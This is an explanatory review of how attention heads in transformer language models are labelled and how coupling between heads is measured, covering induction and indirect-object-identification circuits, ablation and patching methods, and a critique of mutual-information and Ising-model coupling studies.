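# Specialisation and grouping of attention heads in transformers: how coupling between heads is measured and what it shows

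## Attention heads, the residual stream and the two circuits used as test cases

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The input passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. The attention part consists of several units, called attention heads, that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, is a standard test subject in this research. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

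Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have found that many attention heads have an identifiable job, such as attending to the previous token or copying a name. They have also found that some heads depend on the output of others, some can take over the function of others, and some counteract other heads. Several methods are now meant to measure this dependence and use it to sort heads into groups. To judge these methods, readers need to know something about what a head computes and about the two circuits on which nearly all of them are first tested.

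### What one head computes

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is 768 numbers long. It starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Write xᵢ for the stream at position i, after the rescaling step (layer normalisation) that precedes each read. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, each of shape 768 × 64, and uses them as follows:

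- It computes a query qᵢ = W_Qᵀxᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_Kᵀxᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_Vᵀxᵢ at every position, each 64 numbers long.
- For position i it takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position j up to and including i, and divides by √64 = 8. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The weights are the head's attention pattern.
- It averages the values with those weights, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and adds W_O rᵢ, a vector of 768 numbers again, to the residual stream at position i.

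Textbook accounts, including the one in Kadem and Zheng's (2026) review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the last step differently. In these accounts, the layer joins the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head and the layer's output written as a sum of separate head outputs. This is why it is reasonable to treat a head as a unit.

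The same arithmetic determines which heads can affect which. All twelve heads in a layer take the same input, the stream as it stood before that layer, and their outputs are added to the stream only afterwards, so no head can read the output of another head in the same layer. Later layers can read it, because the stream at any depth is the exact sum of everything earlier components have written to it, and a contribution stays there unless a later component cancels it. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect a head in layer 8, directly or through others in between, but a head in layer 8 cannot affect one in layer 3. Heads in the same layer may still show coupling in the broad sense of a measured dependence, for example because they respond to the same words or supply the same information.

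A later head can easily fail to read what an earlier head wrote, because each head reads and writes at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions at a time. To study this, researchers multiply a head's four weight matrices in pairs to get two. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, gives the attention score between two positions as xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / 8. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ, turns the stream at an attended position into what the head writes. In GPT-2 small, both matrices are 768 × 768 but have a rank of at most 64. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, say that QK captures where information comes from and OV captures what information moves.

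The products have a practical advantage over the four factors. As Wang (2026) points out in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, rotating a head's internal 64-dimensional space changes the factors but not the products or the head's effect on the stream. Papers differ in whether they store a factor as 768 × 64 or 64 × 768, so the transposes in their formulas differ too, and a wrong transpose yields a plausible but meaningless score.

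An earlier head's output can affect a later head through the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues named these routes Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. In V-composition, the two heads act like a single "virtual" head that performs their moves in sequence. The coupling coefficient, a score from 0 to 1 for how much one head reads of what another writes, has a version for each route. For K-composition it is ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖), where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

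### Removing and replacing a head's output

Weights show what a head could do. To find out what it contributes on actual text, experimenters interfere with it while the model runs. Ablation removes its contribution. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which is simple, but later layers may rely on its average output as a constant, so removing it can put them in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*. (This is Kevin Wang, not the Wang of the communication map.) They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average, removing whatever varies between inputs and keeping whatever is constant. The average depends on which texts are used to compute it. In their test sentences one name always occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would have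 kept the information that a name was repeated. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. Resample ablation replaces the output with the one the head produced on another, randomly drawn input.

Activation patching is the same substitution with an input chosen to differ from the original in a single respect, such as which name comes first. If the model's answer changes, the head was carrying that information. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which tests a single route from one head to a chosen receiver. It replaces the sending head's output only in the receiver's input and holds all other heads at their original values while computing that input, so the change cannot reach the receiver through a third head.

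### Induction

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. An induction head raises the probability that "Potter" comes next, using information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At the position of "Potter", the previous-token head attends one step back and writes into the residual stream a record that the preceding token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches keys that contain this record, so the head attends to "Potter" and its OV matrix copies that token into the prediction. This is K-composition, because the earlier head affects the induction head through its keys. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, where they found substantial K-composition from only one first-layer head and no notable composition through queries or values.

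A full analysis of the weights is much harder in larger models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour instead. The test runs the model on a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of that sequence. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the repeat only from the earlier part of the sequence, not from ordinary word statistics.

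Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the role of induction heads causally in newer models, though on synthetic sequences rather than ordinary text. Zero ablation of all induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model of 3 billion stayed above chance, but its accuracy fell sharply. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. The existence of induction heads and their copying behaviour are about as well established as anything in the field, but how much else they explain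 in a large model is still open.

### Indirect object identification

The other test case, indirect object identification (IOI), has more parts. The task is to predict the next word of an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object; "John", the subject, occurs twice. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. In 99.3% of them, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit (the raw score that it turns into a probability) than the subject. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, with the rest going to other words. This is probably why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

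A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | records at "went" that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
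| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by the induction route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last token | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | last token | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | last token | "Mary" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | last token | varies by head | takes over when the name movers are missing |

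They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Path patching from each head directly to the output identified three heads with a large positive effect, the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Patching into the name movers' queries then identified the S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching into the values of those four heads revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads.

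In further patching experiments, the team swapped names and positions separately to split the S-inhibition heads' output into two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The logit gap was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed. The S-inhibition heads therefore pass on mostly positional information.

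Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had missed no copies, and the logit gap shrank by only 5% because other heads changed their behaviour and compensated. Removing a head can therefore understate its importance. Of the eight heads the team labelled as backups, four closely resemble name movers and two copy both names about equally. The team chose the eight using an effect-size cut-off that it calls arbitrary. It suspected that dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, caused the backup behaviour, but did not test this.

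IOI is a popular test case because this table lists which heads feed which, so it can serve as an answer key. The key is incomplete, however. The model kept 87% of its logit gap when every head outside the circuit was ablated, but when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. The analysis also doesn't cover the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed. The class labels are not quite settled either. In their replication, Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced duplicate-token head 0.10 with 0.5 and found considerably more previous-token and induction heads than the original list contains. Missing a link such as the one from 8.10 to 9.6 therefore counts against a coupling method, but reporting a pair absent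 from the key may not, since the pair may be something Wang and colleagues did not look for.

### Four different claims about heads

Published work readily switches between describing attention heads as specialised, as coupled, as a community and as a coalition, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Showing that a head is specialised requires a test on controlled inputs that the head passes and most other heads fail. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues fed names through each head's OV matrix and counted how often the same name came out among the top five predictions. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, but less than 20% of the time for an average head. An attention pattern alone is not enough evidence, since Kadem and Zheng recount experiments from 2019 in which very different patterns led to the same predictions. It also helps to name the inputs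 when describing a head's job, because the induction heads in the IOI circuit serve to point at a position rather than to predict the token they attend to.

Coupling is a property of a pair of heads, and two highly specialised heads may not be coupled. A coupling score computed from the weights has to be compared with a null distribution, which gives the scores expected if there were no real structure. Even a high score shows only that a channel exists. Correlated activity shows that two heads are active on the same texts, perhaps because both respond to the same word. The strongest evidence comes from intervening on one head and finding that the other changes in the expected way. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

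A community is a group of heads that a clustering algorithm finds in a table of coupling scores. Most such algorithms also find groups in random numbers, so the communities should at least reappear when the algorithm is rerun with a different random seed, and be more sharply separated than groups found in shuffled data. Showing that a community does something also requires ablating it and comparing the effect with that of ablating random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. Wang, who produced the communication map, ran this test on a community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small. Mean ablation of the community removed 94.7% of the model's gain from copying on repeated random sequences, compared with a median of 1.9% for five control sets.

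Even that result would not make the 30 heads a coalition. In the game-theory sense of the word, the heads are players and every set of heads has a value, for instance how well the model does the task when only that set is working. A set is a coalition if its value exceeds the sum of its members' separate values; for two heads, v({a, b}) > v({a}) + v({b}). Showing this requires the value of the group and the values of its members, all on one scale, and removing the whole group measures neither. The five known induction heads in that community accounted for 60.8% of the copying gain by themselves, and Wang reads the rest as redundant machinery. If anything, redundancy counts against a surplus, because two heads that can each replace the other are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A coalition claim also needs the same comparison for matched random sets, because performance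 seldom rises linearly with the number of working heads, and where the curve bends upwards almost any large set will show a surplus.

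## Finding out what a single head does

To label a head, researchers usually score its attention pattern against a template, project its output onto the vocabulary, ablate it, and then repeat these tests on other inputs. A head can pass one test and fail the next.

### Scoring attention against a template

A template specifies where a head with a given job should attend, and the score is how much of the head's attention goes there. For a previous-token head, this is the weight on the token one step back, averaged over all positions. The induction template uses the repeated random sequence from Olsson and colleagues' test. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens, r₁ … r₅₀, and their repeats, r′₁ … r′₅₀. The expected target at r′ᵢ is rᵢ₊₁, so the score is

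S = (1/50) Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁),

where a is the attention weight. They average this over 1,000 random sequences. A score of 1 means that all the head's attention during the repeat goes to the expected tokens. The score covers prefix matching but not copying.

Templates for grammatical relations also need a baseline. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence. They parsed held-out sentences and counted how often each head put its largest weight on a word in a given relation to the current one. Adjectives mostly stand right before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the neighbouring word will score well without tracking any grammar. The team therefore counted a head as syntactic only if it beat, by at least 10%, a rule that always picks the word at the most common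 distance for that relation. In their English–Russian model, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule. The figures for getting from a noun to its adjective were 74% and 72%, a gap too small to be evidence of a syntactic head.

A high template score shows where a head attends on the inputs tested, but not what the head moves from there or whether any later component uses it. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head attends somewhere even when it has nothing useful to do. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study of a simplified attention layer, heads that don't focus on the relevant token attend to irrelevant ones and add noise.

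### Reading the output as words

A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to activations from earlier in the computation. Applying it to a single head's output shows the tokens whose logits the head raises most.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, found such lists noisy and repetitive, and developed a version that works on many prompts at once. They collect the head's outputs in a matrix with one row per prompt, then find the vocabulary direction that correlates most strongly with all the rows together. They fit the outputs as well as possible using that direction, subtract the fit, and search for the next direction in what remains. The first step, applied to one example, is equivalent to the logit lens. In Mistral-7B,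 a language model with 1,024 heads, one head's top five tokens were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another head's were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". The team labelled this head "Politics", though that label is more a matter of judgement.

To rank heads for a concept, the team restricts the matrix to words for that concept, such as country names, and measures what fraction of the variance in each head's output those words explain. The ranking depends on the choice of words and on the assumption that outputs are sums of word directions. Many heads probably write things that no word stands for, such as the position signal of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. The method therefore works best for heads that write directly to the output, such as name movers, and a head for which it returns an unintelligible list of words may still have a function.

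### Ablating the head

The first large ablation studies date from 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zero-ablated heads one at a time in an English–French translation model. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Removing a head changed the score significantly, at the 1% level, for only eight of the 96 encoder heads, and for four of those eight the score rose. About one of the 96 would pass this test by chance. The largest loss from removing a single head was 0.53 BLEU.

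They then cut whole layers down to their single best head. In Google's 2018 model BERT, this did not significantly reduce performance for any layer. In the translation model, it lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points when done to the last layer that connects the output half to the source sentence. They also removed heads from across the whole model, starting with the least important. They measured importance with a gradient, which is how much the model's loss changes, on average, when the head's output is scaled slightly up or down. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance dropped noticeably, after which it fell sharply.

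Voita and colleagues removed far more heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate, adding a penalty for open gates, and continuing training. On standard translation data, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed. On film subtitles, it lost 0.25 BLEU with all but four removed. The difference from Michel and colleagues' figures probably comes mostly from the extra training, which let the remaining heads adapt. Heads with positional or syntactic functions were the last to be removed, and a model with 17 heads still had every function the team had identified. (Kadem and Zheng's review reverses this finding, reporting the positional heads as among the least important.) With still fewer heads, some positional heads began to track syntax as well. The experiment therefore shows how few heads a model needs after retraining, but it is weaker evidence of how many the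 original model uses.

Later work has confirmed that removing many of a model's heads can have little effect on its performance. The simplified layer in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* needs only about one head per hidden feature of the data. The interpretation has changed, however. Michel and colleagues called a head redundant if removing it made little difference, but the backup heads in the IOI circuit have since undermined that inference. Although ablating one head can show that it matters, showing that it doesn't matter requires removing it together with other heads.

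An ablation tells us more about a head's job when that job predicts damage to one kind of output but not others. Basile and colleagues tested their country heads this way by flipping the sign of the heads' outputs in Mistral-7B and running the model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With eight heads flipped, the model did noticeably worse on questions whose answer is a country, while its score on other questions declined more slowly. Flipping ten random sets of heads, matched in number and layer, had no significant effect. Flipping heads chosen with the plain logit lens lowered scores equally on both kinds of question, so those heads mattered for the task but not for countries in particular.

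The same approach worked for less clearly defined concepts. Flipping 32 heads that the team had ranked for offensive words reduced the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. With random heads, the figures were 113% and 95%. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which also takes images, flipping 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from captions, and the captions kept more than 80% of their quality score. Multiplying the output of 32 such heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%.

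This is good evidence that the heads' outputs carry the concept, since the team could strengthen it as well as weaken it. It is weaker evidence that the model needs these heads, because flipping the sign adds the opposite of a head's usual output, which can disrupt the model more than removing the head would.

### Checking the label on other inputs

These results could be specific to one test set, so Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on a second dataset for each model, taken from a different source. The effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. This suggests that some heads are important across datasets, but it doesn't show what those heads do.

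Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, asked whether different tasks depend on different heads. They fine-tuned a model on two tasks, A and B, and used the gradient measure to find the 30% of heads most important for each. Write RP_A(H_B) for the fraction of its original score on A that the model keeps after losing B's heads. The dissociation score for A is

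D_A = RP_A(H_B) − RP_A(H_A),

and the score for the pair is the average of D_A and D_B. If both are positive, each task suffers more from losing its own heads than from losing the other's. This was the case for all ten task pairs in all seven models tested. The team counts specialisation as distinct when the average reaches 10%, which BERT's base version did for four of the ten pairs. When they froze that model and trained only its output layers, the average over the pairs was 6.32 percentage points lower, so much of the separation seems to have come from the fine-tuning.

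In a BERT model trained on five tasks together, accuracy on a question-answering task was 90.26%. Removing the heads most important to that task lowered it to 57.50%, removing those most important to a paraphrase task lowered it to 60.80%, and removing random heads lowered it only to 85.05%. Nearly all the damage therefore came from losing heads that matter to both tasks, so a head's high importance on one task is a poor reason to name it after that task.

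### One head with several jobs

"Induction head" is one of the best-established labels, but Yin and Steinhardt show how it can mislead. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which supply a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To calculate a head's function-vector score, they took a prompt with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

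They gave every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, an induction score and a function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Yet in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. This link between the scores affects the ablation results. Mean ablation of the top induction heads reduced accuracy on new examples of the task more than ablating random heads did. When they spared the induction heads also in the top 2% for function vectors, the effect shrank to about the random level in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

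Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much prediction improves over the course of a text. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on that measure in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two research groups were, to some extent, using the same name for different abilities.

Heads that score high on both the induction and function-vector measures may do two jobs, or they may have started as induction heads and changed during training. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the second explanation, because function-vector heads without notable induction scores matter too. Two labels can also refer to largely the same thing. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces "symbolic induction heads", identified by a causal test, and notes that their outputs can be thought of as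 function vectors.

### One job spread over many heads

A retrieval head copies a needed token from far back in a long text. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), Wu and colleagues identified a small set of such heads and found that masking them sharply reduced factual accuracy over long contexts, while masking other heads did not. The usual test is to hide a sentence in a long, distracting document and prompt the model to reproduce it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) trains models of up to 8 billion parameters to make better use of these heads, and lists its reliance on this synthetic copying test as a limitation.

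*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored heads at each token the model generates. A head counts as an active retrieval head at a given step if the token it attends to most lies in the hidden sentence and matches the token the model outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads on average were active at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. Masking the active heads at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking an equal number from the fixed list of top retrieval heads. That comparison favours the active heads, though, because the experimenters chose them after seeing which token the model was about to copy.

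Lin and colleagues compared fixed lists of heads with the heads active at each step, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It fell from 0.35 with a list of 20 heads to 0.12 with a list of 100, and they conclude that even a longer fixed list would miss most of the active heads. But 13 heads that all lie within a list of 100 have a similarity of only 0.13 with that list. The result therefore suggests that nearly all the heads active at a typical step come from the same hundred or so, with different ones taking part at different steps. Retrieval still involves many more than 20 heads, but it isn't spread evenly over the model.

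### Heads that attend to the right place but contribute little

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether heads that resemble human processing are the ones a model needs. The model's task is to complete an abstract pattern of words. After AAABAAA, where each letter stands for a word, the answer is B. They had recordings of brain activity (EEG) and eye movements from people doing a version with icons. For each of eight patterns, they averaged the EEG signal from the front of the scalp while participants looked at the icons, then tabulated how much this average differed between patterns. They made the same table from each head's outputs. A head's brain score is the correlation between its table and the EEG table.

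Among the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B, the team found two main attention profiles. "Novelty" heads attend to the symbol that occurs only once, while "repetition" heads attend to repeated symbols. The team turned both profiles into templates and applied them to 16 other models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In all 17 models, the attention of the best-matching novelty heads correlated positively with where people looked (mean correlation 0.37).

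They then zero-ablated heads cumulatively in the order given by each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating random sets of the same size. The concept score in the table below measures how consistently a head's output represents the abstract pattern when the words or the answer format change.

| Order of removal | Largest mean accuracy loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
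|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Match to repetition template | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Match to novelty template | never more than 0.3 points | – |

Over most of the range, removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Tests on eight further tasks, including retrieval and ordinary prose, also found no substantial role for novelty heads. Brain scores were almost unrelated to the heads' causal effect on the answer, with a mean correlation of 0.017.

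The novelty heads are a loose category, since 46.7% of all heads matched the template closely enough to qualify. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the correct answer, and the match with human gaze was much stronger in those five (0.47) than in the other three (0.12). Function-vector heads attended to the same symbol in those five patterns, so where a head attends did not show whether the model depends on it. The study doesn't prove that the novelty heads have no effect, because other heads may have compensated for their loss. The random sets contained the same number of heads but were not matched by layer, so some of the gap may reflect where in the model the novelty heads are.

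## Measuring coupling from what heads do on text

Researchers measure coupling from activity by running a model on many texts, recording what each head does on each text, and calculating how well one head's record predicts another's. They may record the whole attention pattern, its largest weight, the position of that weight, or the length of the head's output vector. The result depends on the model, the texts, and which of these they record.

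Two heads can behave alike because one reads the other's output, or because both respond to something further upstream. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) mentions shared inputs, routing patterns and positional biases as possible shared causes. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads both respond to the repeated name, and neither class needs the other to do so. Activity measures differ mainly in how much of this indirect dependence they remove.

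### Similar attention patterns

The simplest comparison takes two heads' attention weights on the same texts, xₖ and yₖ for each pair of positions k, and computes their correlation,

r = Σₖ(xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √(Σₖ(xₖ − x̄)² · Σₖ(yₖ − ȳ)²).

In GPT-style models, it is best to leave out the pairs in which the attended token comes after the attending token. Every head gives these pairs zero weight, and the shared zeros can raise the correlation.

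An alternative treats each head's weights as a probability distribution over tokens and measures how much the distributions diverge. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence for all n heads of a layer,

JS = H((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n) − (H(p₁) + … + H(pₙ))/n,

where pⱼ is the pattern of head j and H(p) = −Σ p log p is its Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The divergence is zero if all heads attend identically. They averaged it over a validation set and found that translation models whose heads can give tokens a weight of exactly zero had more diverse heads than standard ones. Their number describes a whole layer. For coupling, one would apply the formula to two heads at a time, and with logarithms to base 2 it then runs from 0 (same pattern) to 1 (no overlap).

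Both measures need only ordinary forward passes, but neither corrects for shared causes. Heads that all attend to the first token when no other token is relevant to them will look closely related. Pattern similarity also misses some real coupling. For example, a previous-token head and the induction head that reads its output are the best-established coupled pair, yet they attend to different places. High similarity is at most weak evidence of redundancy, since two heads with the same pattern may copy different information through their OV matrices.

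### Mutual information and its ceiling

Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's state reduces uncertainty about another's. For two recorded quantities X and Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

This measure is zero if the two heads are independent, and it is never negative. It picks up relations that a correlation misses, such as one head being active whenever the other's activity is very high or very low. A shared cause raises it just as a direct link between the heads does.

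The amount of data needed depends on how many states a head can be in. If each head has two states, a pair has only four combinations to count, and 2,000 texts are plenty. With thousands of possible states, most combinations occur once or never, and the usual estimate of mutual information, which puts the observed frequencies into the formula, comes out far too high. A sample of N texts cannot show more than N different states, so neither the estimated entropy nor the estimated mutual information can exceed ln N nats.

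This limit explains the main results of *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026). The study treats heads as agents and assigns an energy to every set of heads. Under several simplifying assumptions, this energy reduces to the joint entropy of the heads' recorded states. The value of a pair (its Harsanyi dividend, in game theory) then equals the mutual information between the two heads, so positive pair values follow from the definition and are not evidence of cooperation.

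Bouchaffra recorded 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and computed pair values for the first layer of BERT and of GPT-2. Nearly all of BERT's pairs have the value 6.215, and ln 500 is 6.2146. Mutual information cannot exceed either head's own entropy, so the estimate can be this high only if each head was in a different state on all 500 examples. This is expected, because the recorded state was the whole sequence of positions that received the head's largest attention weight, and two different texts rarely produce the same sequence. Two unrelated heads would also score 6.215, and shuffling the examples for one head would not change the value. The value is therefore the highest the estimator can give for 500 examples, although Bouchaffra reads it as high redundancy in BERT's first layer. The estimator gives the occasional lower value of 6.204 if a head repeats a state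 on just four pairs of examples.

The claim about triples fails the same check. Every triple value Bouchaffra computed, in BERT, GPT-2 and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, was negative, which the study interprets as redundancy among three heads. With the signs it reports, the value of heads 0, 1 and 2 is

H(0,1) + H(0,2) + H(1,2) − H(0) − H(1) − H(2) − H(0,1,2).

Suppose heads 0 and 2 are at the ceiling. Every joint entropy is then ln 500 as well, and the whole expression reduces to −H(1). In GPT-2 the reported triple value is −5.403. The lowest pair values there are about 5.4, and Bouchaffra notes that head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. Under the same assumption, a pair value involving head 1 is simply H(1). The "higher-order redundancy" is thus very probably the entropy of one head with a minus sign, and three unrelated heads would also give a negative value. (The formula in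 the paper's main text has the opposite sign, which would make the pairs negative and the triples positive. The reported signs match the appendix.)

Bouchaffra also ranked heads for removal, using a head's own entropy plus half its summed mutual information with the other heads in its layer. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4 on GSM8K, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When fewer than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. Near the ceiling, the mutual information terms mostly repeat the head's own entropy, so the ranking largely reflects how varied a head's attention is. It may be a usable pruning rule, but it provides little evidence about coupling.

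### Ising couplings

Recording only two states per head avoids the ceiling and allows a fit that removes some indirect dependence. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, describes a set of units with states sᵢ = +1 or −1 by

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

Here hᵢ sets how often unit i is on, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if units i and j tend to agree once all the others are taken into account. Xu fitted such models to the heads of three language models with about a billion active parameters each, using 2,000 synthetic repeated sequences and, separately, 2,000 natural texts. The recipe has four steps:

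1. Choose one position in each text and record the largest attention weight that each head assigns from there. A high value means that the head is focused on something, whatever that may be.
2. Set the head's state to +1 if this weight is above the head's own median over all the texts, and to −1 otherwise. Every head is then on for half of the texts, so differences in how often heads are on cannot produce couplings.
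3. For each head, fit a logistic regression that predicts its state from the states of all other heads. In an Ising model, the log-odds of sᵢ = +1 are 2hᵢ + 2Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ, so the regression gives all of that head's couplings up to a factor of two. Xu adds a small L2 penalty (λ = 0.001), which discourages large coefficients.
4. Each pair now has two estimates, one from each head's regression. Replace both with their average, (Jᵢⱼ + Jⱼᵢ)/2, and set the diagonal to zero.

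Fitting one head at a time, known as pseudolikelihood, avoids summing over all 2²⁵⁶ combinations of states for 256 heads.

An invented example shows what the regressions add. Head A drives heads B and C, which each match A's state on 90% of texts but have no direct link to each other.

| Pair | Correlation | Mutual information (nats) | Ising coupling, A recorded | Ising coupling, A not recorded |
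|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.10 | – |
| B and C | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.76 |

Correlation and mutual information both give B and C a substantial score. The regression for B gives them a coupling of zero, because A's state is already among the predictors and C's state doesn't improve the prediction. This works only if A, the common cause, is in the data. Without A, the regression can't separate a shared driver from a direct link, and it gives B and C a coupling of 0.76.

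With attention heads, important causes are always missing because the table leaves out tokens and MLPs. The tightest group in Xu's study was five first-layer heads in OLMo 1B. On synthetic sequences, their average coupling strength was 0.336 with one another and 0.058 with the remaining heads. First-layer heads receive only the tokens and their positions, so these couplings must come from the shared input. Ablating the five heads did damage the model, so they may matter to it, but the Ising fit does not show that they are connected.

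Recording more heads can also distort the measured couplings. If one head reads the output of two unrelated earlier heads, including it in the regressions can make those two look coupled. When a head has several near-copies, the regression splits the predictive weight among them, so each may show only a weak coupling to it. The couplings also have no direction, and the method misses any dependence that appears only among three or more heads together. The median split also counts a head that always puts 99% of its attention on the first token as "off" half the time, based on tiny differences.

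The Ising fit did not clearly beat the simpler measure. In both models without expert routing, Xu's groupings of heads based on mutual information between the same two-state records agreed with labels for where each head attends about twice as well as those based on the Ising fit. Xu suggests the median split as a reason, since it removes the constantly active units that the conditional step is meant to correct for. The comparison may also favour mutual information because heads with the same label respond to the same things, and the Ising fit tries to remove the dependence this creates.

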